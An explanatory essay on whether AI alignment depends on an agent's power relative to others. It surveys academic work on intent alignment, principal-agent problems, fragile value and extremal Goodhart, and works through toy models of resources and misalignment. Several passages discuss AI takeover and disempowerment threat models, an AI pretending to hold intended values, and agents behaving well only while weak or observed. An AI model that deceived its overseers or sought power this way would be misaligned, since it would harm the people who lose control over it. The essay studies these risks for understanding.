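# Is alignment a property of an agent alone, or of its power relative to others?

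## What do "aligned" and "relative power" mean?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. People usually call a system "aligned" or "misaligned" to describe its own values, much as they call a person honest or dishonest. But no two humans share exactly the same values, and most humans live together safely, partly because none of them can override the rest. This raises the question of whether alignment is a property of an agent alone or also depends on its power relative to others.

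Suppose a woman works as a clerk in a town's planning office. She is fairly honest, puts her family first and dislikes street markets. As a clerk she can leave a trader's application at the bottom of the pile, but the trader can complain to her supervisor. Later the town elects her mayor. Now she can propose moving the markets to the ring road, but the council can vote the plan down and the voters can replace her. Finally, suppose she becomes a ruler whom nobody can remove. She closes the markets, and the traders lose their living and have nobody to complain to. Her values are the same throughout. In which role is she misaligned with the traders?

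One natural answer is "only as ruler", which makes alignment depend on power. Another is "in all three", because the clerk already wanted the wrong thing and her modest position kept it from mattering much. *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non AI agents*, an online post, raises the same doubt on a larger scale. It attributes the main danger of advanced AI to superhuman ability rather than bad goals, and asks if it matters whether such ability goes to a machine, a person, a government or a business.

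### Aligned with whom?

An agent is anything we can usefully describe as pursuing goals, such as a person, a company or an AI system. A principal is the person or group on whose behalf an agent acts, or with whom someone says the agent is aligned. Both terms come from economics. LaCroix (2026) explains in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one actor delegates decisions to another who may not serve the first's interests, as with shareholders and managers or citizens and their representatives. An agent may have several principals at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names three for Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users.

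In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is usually called intent alignment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano defined a misaligned system as one that is not trying to do what we want.

Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant can still misread an instruction or overlook a side effect. If the assistant buys apples because they think H likes them, but H prefers oranges, the assistant is mistaken but still aligned. The definition concerns motives, so more knowledge or skill would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. Christiano also calls the definition extremely imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and even less clear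 what "what H wants" means.

Alignment in this sense is always alignment with somebody. LaCroix argues that to ask whether a system is aligned, one has to know for whom, to what degree and by what standard. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that a very powerful AI perfectly aligned with a small group could help that group subjugate everyone else.

If alignment is a match between what the agent is trying to do and what the principal wants, the match can stay the same while the agent's power rises or falls. Loyalty also relates one person to another, and a soldier does not become less loyal to the king when he is made a general. Christiano makes one exception, for an assistant that cannot even recognise the principal or communicate with them. In that case, it may be meaningless to ask whether the two are aligned. But this exception depends on whether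 the agent has the minimum ability it needs to have motives about the principal at all, and not on how strong the principal or anyone else is.

An agent is aligned by shared values when it acts well towards others because it wants what they want, or cares about them. It is aligned by incentives when it acts well towards them because doing so serves its own goals in its present situation.

When people judge alignment by results, their verdict is more likely to depend on the agent's power. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates two uses of "misaligned". In one, a system departs from a target set beforehand, such as a user's intentions. In the other, people call the system misaligned because harm followed. Großmann imagines an AI in the year 2000 that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The system did nothing wrong by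 the intentions and knowledge of its time, but if transformers later contributed to a disaster, someone judging only by results would have to call it misaligned. Großmann concludes that harm alone cannot establish misalignment, and that a misaligned system may happen to do no harm. Strong agents can do more harm than weak ones with the same motives, so people who judge by results will find more "misalignment" among the strong.

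### Power to do things and power over people

"Power" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, from power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who develops a cure for cancer and grows rich gains power-to, and so do the patients. Power-over, in Bales's account, comes at the expense of another party's independence, but it need not be objectionable. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good.

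Bales calls illegitimate power over someone "domination" and notes that it requires only the ability to control them. The ruler in the example dominates the traders even in years when she leaves the markets alone, because nothing checks her power to interfere.

Power to do things can turn into power over people, or leave them with less. Bales's main example is resources. A new mining technique may increase the supply for everybody, but an agent can also gain resources by stealing them or by taking the most accessible part of a limited stock.

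Here, relative power means how far an agent can get its way when others resist, compared with how far they can get theirs when it resists. Even if the mayor and the ruler have the same budget and staff, the ruler has more relative power because a council and an electorate can stop only the mayor. An agent has human-scale power when it has roughly as much power as one ordinary person, so that others can resist, replace or outvote it.

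*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) separates three factors in relative power, using a model in which humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Capability is how much of its goal the AI produces per unit of resources. Resource share is the fraction of all resources the AI controls. Independence is the fraction of its productivity the AI keeps when humans receive less than they need to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it uses. The AI's output is its capability times its resource share, multiplied in that case by its independence.

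An example with invented numbers shows why the three matter separately. Suppose the AI's capability is 10 and humans need a share of 0.3 to keep things running. If the AI leaves them that share, it produces 10 × 0.7 = 7. If it takes 0.9 of everything and its independence is only 0.1, it produces 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so even an AI that maximizes only its own output would leave humans their share. If its independence rises to 0.9, it needs little human help, and taking 0.9 becomes the better choice because it produces 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. Raising capability from 10 to 100 instead would multiply every output by ten without changing which choice is better.

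People show the same differences. A gifted employee may own far less than a dull heir, and a dictator may control most of a country's wealth but still depend on his guards. Relative power also depends on more than these three quantities. Mohseni includes how much worse off humans can make the AI if the two sides fail to agree.

Power is not always comparable, either. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing something about its goals. For example, a seat on the council and a chain of shops may be hard to compare. Tarsney finds the idea of power-seeking more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A discussion of alignment can therefore safely contrast a clerk with a ruler, but finer distinctions between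 the two may not be reliable.

### Four claims about alignment and power

In a passage quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei expects problems especially when AI systems pass from being less powerful than humans to being more powerful, because the range of things they could do, including hiding and deceiving, then expands radically. Many people find this plausible. They may have quite different things in mind when they agree, though, because at least four claims connect alignment with power:

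1. Whether the word "aligned" applies to an agent depends on its relative power.
2. How much alignment an agent needs depends on its relative power.
3. Gaining power changes an agent's values.
4. Weakness hides an agent's values.

In the story, the clerk's values stay the same when she becomes a ruler, and we know what they are. If she is still more worrying as a ruler than as a clerk, the reason must be either what "aligned" means or how much alignment a ruler needs.

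In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong claims that an AI is aligned only in certain circumstances and at certain levels of power. A spam filter is aligned as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages. An oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, is aligned as long as it stays contained. Armstrong allows one hypothetical exception, a "friendly AI" that would be aligned in almost all circumstances and at every level of power. He adds that even humans are not unconditionally aligned with themselves, since circumstances can lead them to act against their own interests.

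Armstrong gives a longer argument in *ALBA can you be aligned at increased capacity*. A human trains a weak AI, a strengthened version of that AI trains the next, and so on up a chain. In the best case, the goal passed along the chain matches human happiness in all ordinary circumstances. Even then, one agent is eventually strong enough to take over and push the world into extraordinary circumstances, where its goal no longer matches human happiness (an effect called extremal Goodhart). The result is probably disastrous. Since the goal stayed the same while capacity grew, Armstrong thinks it makes no sense to call an agent aligned without reference to its capacity.

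A commenter on the post replied that a goal which fits human values only in the foreseen cases was never aligned in general, and that a goal based on the underlying values would stay aligned however much the agent's capacity grew. Armstrong had already allowed for this view, writing that in one sense the trouble began with the last agent and in another sense with the first. Both sides agree about what the agents would do, but they disagree about whether to use "aligned" like "safe" or like "fragile". A glass packed in straw can be both, because its safety depends on the straw while its fragility depends only on the glass.

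In *Intrinsic vs extrinsic alignment*, Alfonso Pérez Escudero sides with Armstrong on how to use the word "aligned". In his example, an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible over ten years. Making them honestly yields a million, while killing all humans and using their resources yields ten million, so the AI kills them. People could prevent this by rewriting the goal so that killing counts as infinitely bad. They could also leave the goal alone and change the world, for instance with a law under which any misbehaviour leads to the destruction of every paperclip made so far, which reduces the yield from killing to a hundred thousand. In both cases the AI chooses by the same rule and leaves the humans alive, and Pérez Escudero calls it properly aligned. Christiano would not call it aligned in both, because in his 2018 essay alignment means avoiding the difference in preferences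 altogether, and shutting an AI in a secure box is a different way of coping with that difference.

If careful speakers stop calling an agent "aligned" when only its power has changed, that supports the claim that alignment depends on relative power. So does finding that the word predicts conduct better when a level of power is specified. If speakers say instead that the agent "was misaligned all along", they are using the word for its values alone. A commenter on Pérez Escudero's post gave a practical reason for wanting this second use. To make a chess program walk its king to the centre of the board by outside pressure alone, one has to be able to outplay it, and a human cannot outplay even a moderately good program. An arrangement that holds only while the overseers are stronger deserves a different name from one that holds regardless of their strength.

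**The need depends on power.** Here the meaning of "aligned" can stay fixed while the degree of alignment required changes with the agent's power. Mohseni gives the AI a degree of alignment between 0 and 1, which is the weight it places on human welfare relative to its own goal. He defines the required degree as the lowest at which humans and AI both end up better off than they would be without each other. More generally, required alignment is how close an agent's values must at least be to others' for them to be treated acceptably, given the agent's power. The AI's own degree of alignment is a fact about the AI, so one can accept that the requirement rises with power and still hold that alignment is a property of the agent alone.

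The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, objects to the high standard some writers set, under which an AI is aligned only if people would happily give it arbitrary power. In an online exchange, Carlsmith adds that good outcomes in the real world almost always come from a mixture of limited options and decent motives, with humans as the obvious example. *Types and degrees of alignment* includes a grade for roughly that case, "human-level alignment", in which an AI cares about people about as much as typical humans do. It warns that such an AI might do almost anything under the wrong circumstances.

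The claim gains support if the same gap in values does little damage when an agent is weak and great damage when it is strong. It fails if the degree of alignment required does not change with the agent's power. That could happen because small differences in values have only small effects however hard an agent pursues its values, or because trade and law protect people even from strong agents that do not share their values, as the AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued.

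**Power changes values.** Conduct alone is weak evidence for this causal claim, because conduct can change while values stay the same. The ruler closes the markets with the same values she had as a clerk. Measuring what people care about before and after they gain power would give better evidence. Ideally, chance would decide who gets the power, because people who seek office may already differ from others. If the values of those who gain power shift and the values of similar people who gained none do not, the claim holds. If only conduct changes, the options that came with power explain the change.

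**Weakness hides values.** An agent may behave well because it is pretending, or because it has never had the chance to do otherwise, so its good conduct while weak is poor evidence of what it would do if it were strong. Private statements, plans, or conduct when the agent believed itself unobserved would support this claim if they dated from before its rise and matched what it later did openly. If people's behaviour in minor posts turned out to predict their behaviour in high ones, weakness would be hiding little. An official who is honest for twenty years and steals in the first month after promotion fits both this claim and the claim that power changes values. To tell which is true, one would have to know what the official wanted during those twenty years.

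## Are ordinary people aligned with one another?

Most clerks never become rulers, and hardly anyone would call them misaligned with neighbours who want somewhat different things from life. Perhaps ordinary people are aligned with one another in a sense that allows a good deal of disagreement, or perhaps the word doesn't apply to them at all.

### The case that nobody is aligned with anybody

One participant in a 2022 online discussion denied being aligned with humanity, or with any other person, in the sense in which people want AI systems to be aligned with them. The participant also claimed to be a nice person whom the world should be unusually happy to see in power, and expected to pass most of that power on quickly. The participant added that humanity is not even the right kind of thing to be aligned with.

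Christiano's definition helps explain this denial. An aligned agent is trying to do what its principal wants, and good neighbours do not do that for each other. A good neighbour respects your wishes up to a point while living her own life. She turns her music down at eleven and would call you an ambulance, but she would not repaint her house just because you wanted her to. Treating humanity as the principal raises a further difficulty, because eight billion people do not all want the same thing.

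In the same year, an evolutionary psychologist asked which humans an AI is supposed to be aligned with. Suppose a household robot serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. It cannot please all five all the time. Or suppose an AI advises a platoon. The lieutenant, the sergeants and the soldiers all want to win and survive, but they have different careers, families and attitudes to risk, and the civilians nearby did not ask for the platoon to come. The psychologist concluded that if people are not aligned with each other even in small groups, it will be very hard to align an AI with people in general.

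LaCroix gives a more general version of this worry. If "human values" means whatever all people's preferences have in common, each additional person shrinks the set, until it is effectively empty. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each person accepts any given preference with probability 0.9, independently of everyone else. Twenty people would all accept about 12% of preferences, and a hundred people about 0.003%. Real preferences are not independent, so the real set would shrink more slowly. LaCroix thinks the values that remain are abstract ones like justice and welfare, which are too coarse to determine what a system should do.

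Surveys confirm that the differences are large. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. They found that national values moved apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Within regions, however, values converged. This may partly explain why disagreement disrupts daily life less than the global figures suggest, since most people deal mainly with others from their own region.

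All of this shows that people do not share every preference, but it is less clear that alignment requires them to. The psychologist who asked "which humans?" also thinks most people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault, and assault as worse than theft. People who disagree about everyday matters, such as where to set the thermostat, can usually agree not to attack one another, and agreement of that kind is a good part of what we want from neighbours.

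### Aligned with a principal, for a task

"Aligned" describes people better when one of them is acting for another. A taxi driver who takes you to the station by the shortest route is aligned with you for that ride, whatever he thinks of your politics. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, note that people delegate a task because the agent is more able, knows more or has time to spare. The agent needs some freedom to use those advantages, and that freedom also lets a misaligned agent do damage, so even hiring a taxi gives the driver a little power.

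Economists have usually assumed that principal and agent want different things. In the standard models, as Korinek and Balwit explain, the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does and looks for rewards and penalties that would make the agent serve the principal anyway. With AI, the usual question is instead how to give the agent the right goals. But people also try to shape each other's goals, as parents do with their children and managers do when they try to "inspire" their staff.

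LaCroix lists three information gaps that cause trouble in these models, and an employer can face all three with one employee. Before hiring, she cannot tell how able or honest the applicant is (adverse selection). Afterwards, when he works from home, she cannot see whether he is working hard or watching television (moral hazard). And if she catches him being careless, she may be unable to prove it to a court (non-verifiability).

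Estate agents are a well-studied example. Suppose an agent keeps 1.5% of the sale price, and waiting another fortnight would raise that price by $10,000. The seller would gain $9,850. The agent would gain $150 for two more weeks of work, and so has a reason to tell the seller to take the first decent offer. *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared houses that agents sold for clients with houses they sold for themselves. The agents' own houses sold for about 3.7% more and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer, after controlling for many features of the houses. The distortion was larger where the agent had a larger advantage in knowledge over the client.

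Later work casts doubt on that result. In *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (2020), Liu, Nowak and colleagues added information from written descriptions of the properties, and the premium on agents' own houses dissipated. An earlier version, *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (2018), reproduced a premium of 3 to 4% in Phoenix and Atlanta without the text, but the premium disappeared when the text was included. Agents may own houses that are better in ways the older data missed. The temptation is real, then, but it is uncertain how far agents give in to it. Evidence can settle this question because there is a definite principal and a definite task, and we can compare what agents do for a client with what they do for themselves, whereas nobody could run the same test on whether an estate agent is aligned with humanity.

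Conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble between principals and agents, a point LaCroix takes from economics. In the idealized model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that rewards good service, even if their goals conflict. A fruit picker may not care about the farm, but if the farmer can count and inspect the boxes, paying by the box may get the fruit picked. Two people with the same goal can still fail for lack of information. A gardener who wants exactly the garden you want may dig up the bulbs you planted last autumn and forgot to mention.

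LaCroix would count the gardener's mistake as an alignment problem, since it arises from an information gap between principal and agent. For Christiano, the mistake is like buying apples for someone who prefers oranges, so the gardener is still aligned, while the indifferent fruit picker's alignment is doubtful at best. A farmer or householder who cares only about results would probably rank the fruit picker above the gardener.

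Elected officials have too many principals for either standard to give one answer. Some of the mayor's voters want street markets and others want somewhere to park. If most voters agree with her that the markets should move to the ring road, moving them aligns her with the majority but not with the traders. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, in which it also takes into account everyone else its actions affect. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarization, and leaves it running. The system does what Mark wants but harms everyone else. People can also harm others by serving an employer loyally, as a lawyer does when she helps a factory owner keep polluting a river.

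When principals disagree, somebody has to decide whose interests come first. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, treats this as partly a question of governance. It also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which accepts correction from legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. Good employees are corrigible in this sense. A bookkeeper, for example, should let her employer correct her entries but refuse an instruction to forge them.

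### Aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost

LaCroix sorts these difficulties along three axes. The objectives axis concerns how well the agent's formal goal captures what the principal wants. The information axis concerns how well the principal can observe and check the agent. The principals axis concerns how many people have a stake in what the agent does, and how much they disagree.

Predictive policing has problems on all three. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the system learns from arrest records, which partly measure where the police have been patrolling. More patrols produce more arrests, which lead the system to recommend more patrols in the same streets. The residents cannot inspect the system, and they may want something different from what the police department wants. Fixing one of these problems need not fix the others. For example,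 a fully transparent system could still serve the department against the residents' interests.

LaCroix therefore proposes to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. These questions have sensible answers when asked about people. A babysitter who lets the children stay up an hour late may be aligned enough with the parents for one evening, and a stricter arrangement, such as a camera in the living room, may be worse than the lost hour. The babysitter doesn't have to share the parents' views on religion, or even on bedtimes.

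LaCroix also expects alignment to become harder as a system becomes more general, operates in more places and affects a greater variety of people. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had an objective that its makers could state precisely, and few people had a direct stake in it. By the same reasoning, a piano tuner is much easier to align than a mayor. When a clerk becomes mayor, many more people have a claim on her conduct, and many of them disagree with one another. She can thus become less aligned, on average, with the people she affects even though her values haven't changed. This is one way power could affect alignment, but the effect comes from the number and variety of people with a claim on the agent's conduct, so it would apply equally to a widely used system that anybody could switch off.

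LaCroix's direct discussion of power mostly treats it as a difference in information. Developers and companies know how a system works and how they chose its objectives, while the people it affects often cannot inspect it or challenge its decisions. Much power over people does work this way, including the estate agent's. But the ruler may close the markets openly. The traders then know what she is doing and why, yet this does not help them, because they have no vote to withhold and no contract to offer. In the fruit picker's case, information was enough only because the farmer could refuse to pay.

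### A region instead of a point

Human disagreement can also support a more hopeful conclusion about AI. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people's values would probably still differ somewhat after they had reflected for as long as they liked. Even one person might arrive at different values depending on accidents in how the reflection went. Human values therefore occupy a region in the space of possible values, not a single point. If an AI's values fall inside that region, a future shaped by them should be no worse for you, in expectation, than one shaped by other people's values.

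On this argument, AI developers only have to get an AI's values close enough to human values, and Grace notes that nobody knows how close that is. People learn many of their values from examples, so an AI that also learns from examples might differ from its teachers by about as much as people differ from each other. Grace makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have learned the intended values, since its real values could be almost anything. Incentives also keep agents with bad values in line if those values are not too far outside the human range, though Grace thinks this margin is probably smaller for more capable agents.

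The argument is strongest against the idea that any mismatch in values leads to disaster, since every person would then be a disaster to every other. It is less reassuring about an AI with great power, even leaving aside what small differences may do when an agent pursues its goals to extremes. Human values vary widely, and some people hold values that would make you unwilling to let them run a town. An AI that is no worse than another person is reassuring if it has another person's power, but if it alone decides the future, the fair comparison is with a dictator picked at random from the human race.

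A random dictator can also be worse for people than letting them all have a say. Grace mentions, while making a different point, one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Given enough energy for both projects, they can satisfy both wishes by filling the world with red cubes. If either rules alone and ignores the other's wish, the other may get nothing. Either ruler's values would be inside the region, but the other person would do worse than if neither could ignore the other.

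### Putting a number on misalignment

If alignment comes in degrees and depends on who is involved, it might be possible to measure it. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, do this by adapting a model of controversy in human populations. Their measure applies to any mixture of people and AI systems, and it needs a "problem area", such as grocery shopping, in which the agents may have goals. It works as follows:

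1. Give each agent at most one goal in the problem area, and a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the agent cares about that area.
2. Give each pair of goals a conflict value, from 0 if they are fully compatible to 1 if they exclude each other.
3. For each pair of agents, multiply the conflict between their goals by the geometric mean of their weights, √(w₁ × w₂).
4. Average the results over all pairs of agents to get the misalignment in that area.
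5. Average over all the problem areas to get an overall score.

If everyone cares as much as possible, the score for one area is the chance that two agents drawn at random have incompatible goals. The geometric mean keeps the score low when one of the two hardly cares. With weights of 1 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.1, while the ordinary average would be about 0.5.

Kierans and colleagues work through a case with a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, the retailer wants to clear its stock, and the recommender's goal is to maximize the value of each purchase. With weights and conflict values that they chose for illustration, the sums come out like this:

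| Pair | Conflict | Weights | Conflict × √(w₁ × w₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.25 |

The average of the last column is 0.42. For groceries, where the customer wants convenience at a low price and every conflict value is 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.09. The overall score is 0.26. The same three agents are thus fairly well aligned over groceries and much less so over late-night bargains, which fits ordinary experience.

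Their larger example concerns self-driving cars and pedestrians. The eight problem areas come from a driving simulator's list of penalized events, such as hitting a pedestrian, running a red light or blocking the road. Both sides aim to avoid all eight, but Kierans and colleagues assume the two sides may conflict over how to do so. They took the cars' weights from the simulator's penalties and estimated the pedestrians' weights themselves. They simulated populations of 1,000 agents with different proportions of cars and pedestrians.

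Misalignment was highest when the two groups were equal in size. But it stayed low in almost every case, even with every conflict set to its maximum, because most of the weights were low. Under maximum conflict, an evenly divided population scores about 0.11 with the study's weights, but would score 0.50 if all the weights were 1. Collisions with pedestrians, to which the pedestrians give a weight of 0.99, would score about 0.35 on their own, but averaging them with seven less important areas lowers the overall figure. Since the conflicts are assumptions and half the weights are guesses, the study illustrates how the formula behaves but does not measure how misaligned cars and pedestrians really are.

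A car can kill a pedestrian, who can do little more than dent the car, but the formula doesn't account for this difference in power. Conflict between two goals is the same in both directions, every agent is equally likely to be drawn, and Kierans and colleagues state that the model leaves out power dynamics. The score does still depend on which other agents are present, so it can change when newcomers with different goals arrive, even if nobody already there has changed.

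For example, a town has 100 people who all care fully about the street markets, and 99 want to keep them while one wants to close them. The lone opponent is in 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs of people, so misalignment is 99/4,950, or 0.02. It is the same whether she is a clerk or a ruler whom nobody can remove.

Kierans and colleagues mention that one could artificially scale up some parts of the population, but they advise against it because they want the measure to help align AI more fairly. Scaling would also be an unreliable way to represent power. Counting the opponent a hundred times raises the town's score from 0.02 to 0.50. But counting her ten thousand times, as might seem right for a ruler whom nobody can resist, brings it back down to 0.02, because nearly every draw then pairs her with herself.

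## Why would the same difference in values do more harm in a more powerful agent?

The woman who wants the street markets closed disagrees with the traders just as much whether she is a clerk or the ruler of the town. But power gives her more resources to pursue what she wants and more options, including some that nobody had to worry about when she was a clerk. Either can turn a small disagreement into a large loss. The size of the loss depends partly on whether the good things in people's lives are worth much without one another.

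### Fragile value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom. It might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind wants the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody. A third cares about everything except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though he is not sure that such a mind is possible. Each mind lacks one component of human value, and he thinks that losing it would remove nearly all the worth of the future. He claims that more than one omission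 would be this bad, but not that every omission would.

Yudkowsky argues that most goal-seekers other than humans would explore just long enough to find a good option and then stick to it. He thinks humans get bored because evolution happened to give them a liking for novelty for its own sake.

Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens when one set of values decides everything, and all three minds in his examples control the whole future. If the mind without boredom lived in a rented flat on an ordinary salary, it might play the same record every evening and would at worst disturb its neighbours.

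Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) treats extremal Goodhart as the closest thing to a formal argument for why a small error in values matters so much in a very powerful agent. Extremal Goodhart, the effect behind Armstrong's chain of ever stronger AIs, occurs when a measure that works well over ordinary options fails at the extreme. Suppose a mayor wants pleasant streets and uses quiet as her measure. She can resurface a road or reroute lorries, and among options like these the quieter street is usually more pleasant. A ruler with unlimited power has many more options, and could make the town quietest by removing its inhabitants, but that would not make the streets pleasant.

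In Carlsmith's version, once the correlation has broken down, the highest possible score on the slightly wrong measure is no evidence of an option's true value. You should then expect the option to be about as good as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth roughly nothing to anybody. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, because someone would still have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. Quiet fails badly as a measure because there is an easy way to get a great deal of it that nobody wants, but other measures may not have this problem.

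### If AIs are dangerous, why not other people?

This argument is not specific to machines, and Carlsmith's "An even deeper atheism" applies it to people. The "atheism" in the title is a refusal to trust minds outside one's control. Yudkowsky does not trust AIs to steer the future but has some trust in human hearts, and Carlsmith asks whether Yudkowsky's premises allow that trust.

Yudkowsky's premises are that some agent will gain control of the future and pursue its values as hard as it can, and that slightly wrong values pursued that hard produce a worthless future. People's values also differ. Some of Carlsmith's own friends would be content with one perfect experience repeated forever, or with life in an experience machine that supplies pleasant illusions. By this reasoning, these friends would destroy nearly everything of value if they gained such control. Classical utilitarians want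 as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care above all about preventing suffering. The two groups have similar bodies and upbringings and even read the same blogs, but at the extreme the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would leave it empty. Selfishness makes the problem worse, because two egoists with the same idea of a good life each want it for themselves.

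Ordinary life rarely reveals these differences. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track for several stations. Passengers going only that far can take any of the trains, but the lines end on opposite sides of the map.

Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient empirical hypothesis that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Yudkowsky himself argues that the world corrects false beliefs but not goals, so an AI that reflects on its goals could end up with almost any goals. Carlsmith asks why the same would not hold for humans, who also start from a muddle of drives. Two humans start with more similar drives than a human and an AI do, but the argument doesn't specify how similar those drives must be to make people safe.

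Taken to its end, this reasoning implies that you should treat everyone else as a paperclip maximizer and want to rule alone. Even then, you could trust only your present self with the universe, because a book, a love affair or indigestion might slightly change your values by tomorrow. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximizer. Anyone else who rejects it has to give up or qualify a premise, or find some fact about humans that makes their differences in values harmless.

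Carlsmith points to the premise that one agent becomes dictator of everything, which is frightening whoever the agent is. People might not like what their neighbours would do with absolute power, but their way of living together "involves a heavy dose of not having to find out". Carlsmith writes that, seen this way, the alignment problem begins to look more like a story about the balance of power than one about values.

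Carlsmith warns against relying on this balance of power. AI may upset it, and several powerful AIs may be no better for humans than one. If one AI wants staples, another wants thumbtacks and neither cares about people, they may bargain with each other and leave humans out because humans have too little to offer. More AIs with different values give more chances for one to share ours, but if only a tiny range of values is good enough, a few more AIs will probably miss it too. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need at least enough power to protect themselves, but not all of it. Matthew Barnett has replied that if adding agents with different values were bad for us in itself, ordinary population growth would be too.

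### Food, water and a hundred units

A small example can separate the effect of power from the effect of fragility. A town has 100 units of resources to spend on food and clean water, which cost one unit each. The townspeople's welfare is the square root of food times water, so either good is worthless without the other. Welfare is highest, at 50, when they buy 50 of each. One agent controls a share *s* of the resources and cares only about food. The others see what it buys and spend their own share to make up for it.

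The agent does no harm as long as it has half of the resources or less. For example, if it has 30 of the 100 units, it buys 30 of food, and the others buy 20 of food and 50 of water. If the agent's share *s* is more than one half, the others spend everything on water and there is still too little. The town then has 100*s* of food and 100(1 − *s*) of water, so its welfare is 100√(*s*(1 − *s*)).

If the two goods are music and gardens instead of food and water, and welfare is the sum of the square roots of their amounts, an even split is still best. But a town without gardens can still enjoy its music.

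| Agent's share | First good | Second good | Loss with food and water | Loss with music and gardens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 40% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 80% | 23% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 29% |

The agent's values are the same in every row. With food and water, which are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, the agent goes from harmless to ruinous as its share of control rises from half to all. With music and gardens, the town loses less than a third of its welfare even when the agent has absolute control. The harm therefore depends on both the agent's share and how fragile the value is.

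The harm also depends on how the others respond. If they did not notice what the agent was buying and kept dividing their own money evenly between food and water, an agent with half the resources would leave the town with 75 of food and 25 of water, a loss of 13%. People are harmless to each other partly because others are usually free to make up for what one person neglects.

The same town illustrates Carlsmith's warning. If three agents who want paperclips, staples and thumb-tacks respectively share 99 units, the townspeople have one unit left. Spending half of it on food and half on water gives them 1% of the welfare they could have had. They would have done better under the single agent who held 99 units and spent them all on food. But if two agents hold 49.5 units each, and one buys only food and the other only water, the townspeople lose nothing. Dividing power among other agents protects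 the townspeople if those agents' projects together happen to provide what people need to live, or if the townspeople keep enough power of their own.

The example probably understates the danger, because an agent with 99 units can buy more food but cannot do anything new, such as emptying the town to make it quiet. If it could, extremal Goodhart would add to the losses in the table.

### Goals that leave something out

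*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world but can change it only through a robot, whose goal includes only some of these attributes. The paper's example is a social network whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The recommendation system's goal includes only the first two, which are easier to measure. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so more of one thing eventually means less of another.

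As long as any diversity remains, the system can cut a little and use the space for something that brings in revenue. So if it ever stops making changes, every attribute left out of its objective will be at its minimum. This can happen even if the system has nothing against diversity.

Whether this is a disaster depends on what the minimum is like. The main theorem gives conditions under which the human's utility eventually falls to any level one cares to name, however low:

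1. The human wants more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.
2. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
3. At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. How far is enough depends on *u* and on the robot's goal.
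4. The robot pursues the same goal all the way, and nobody stops it or changes the goal.

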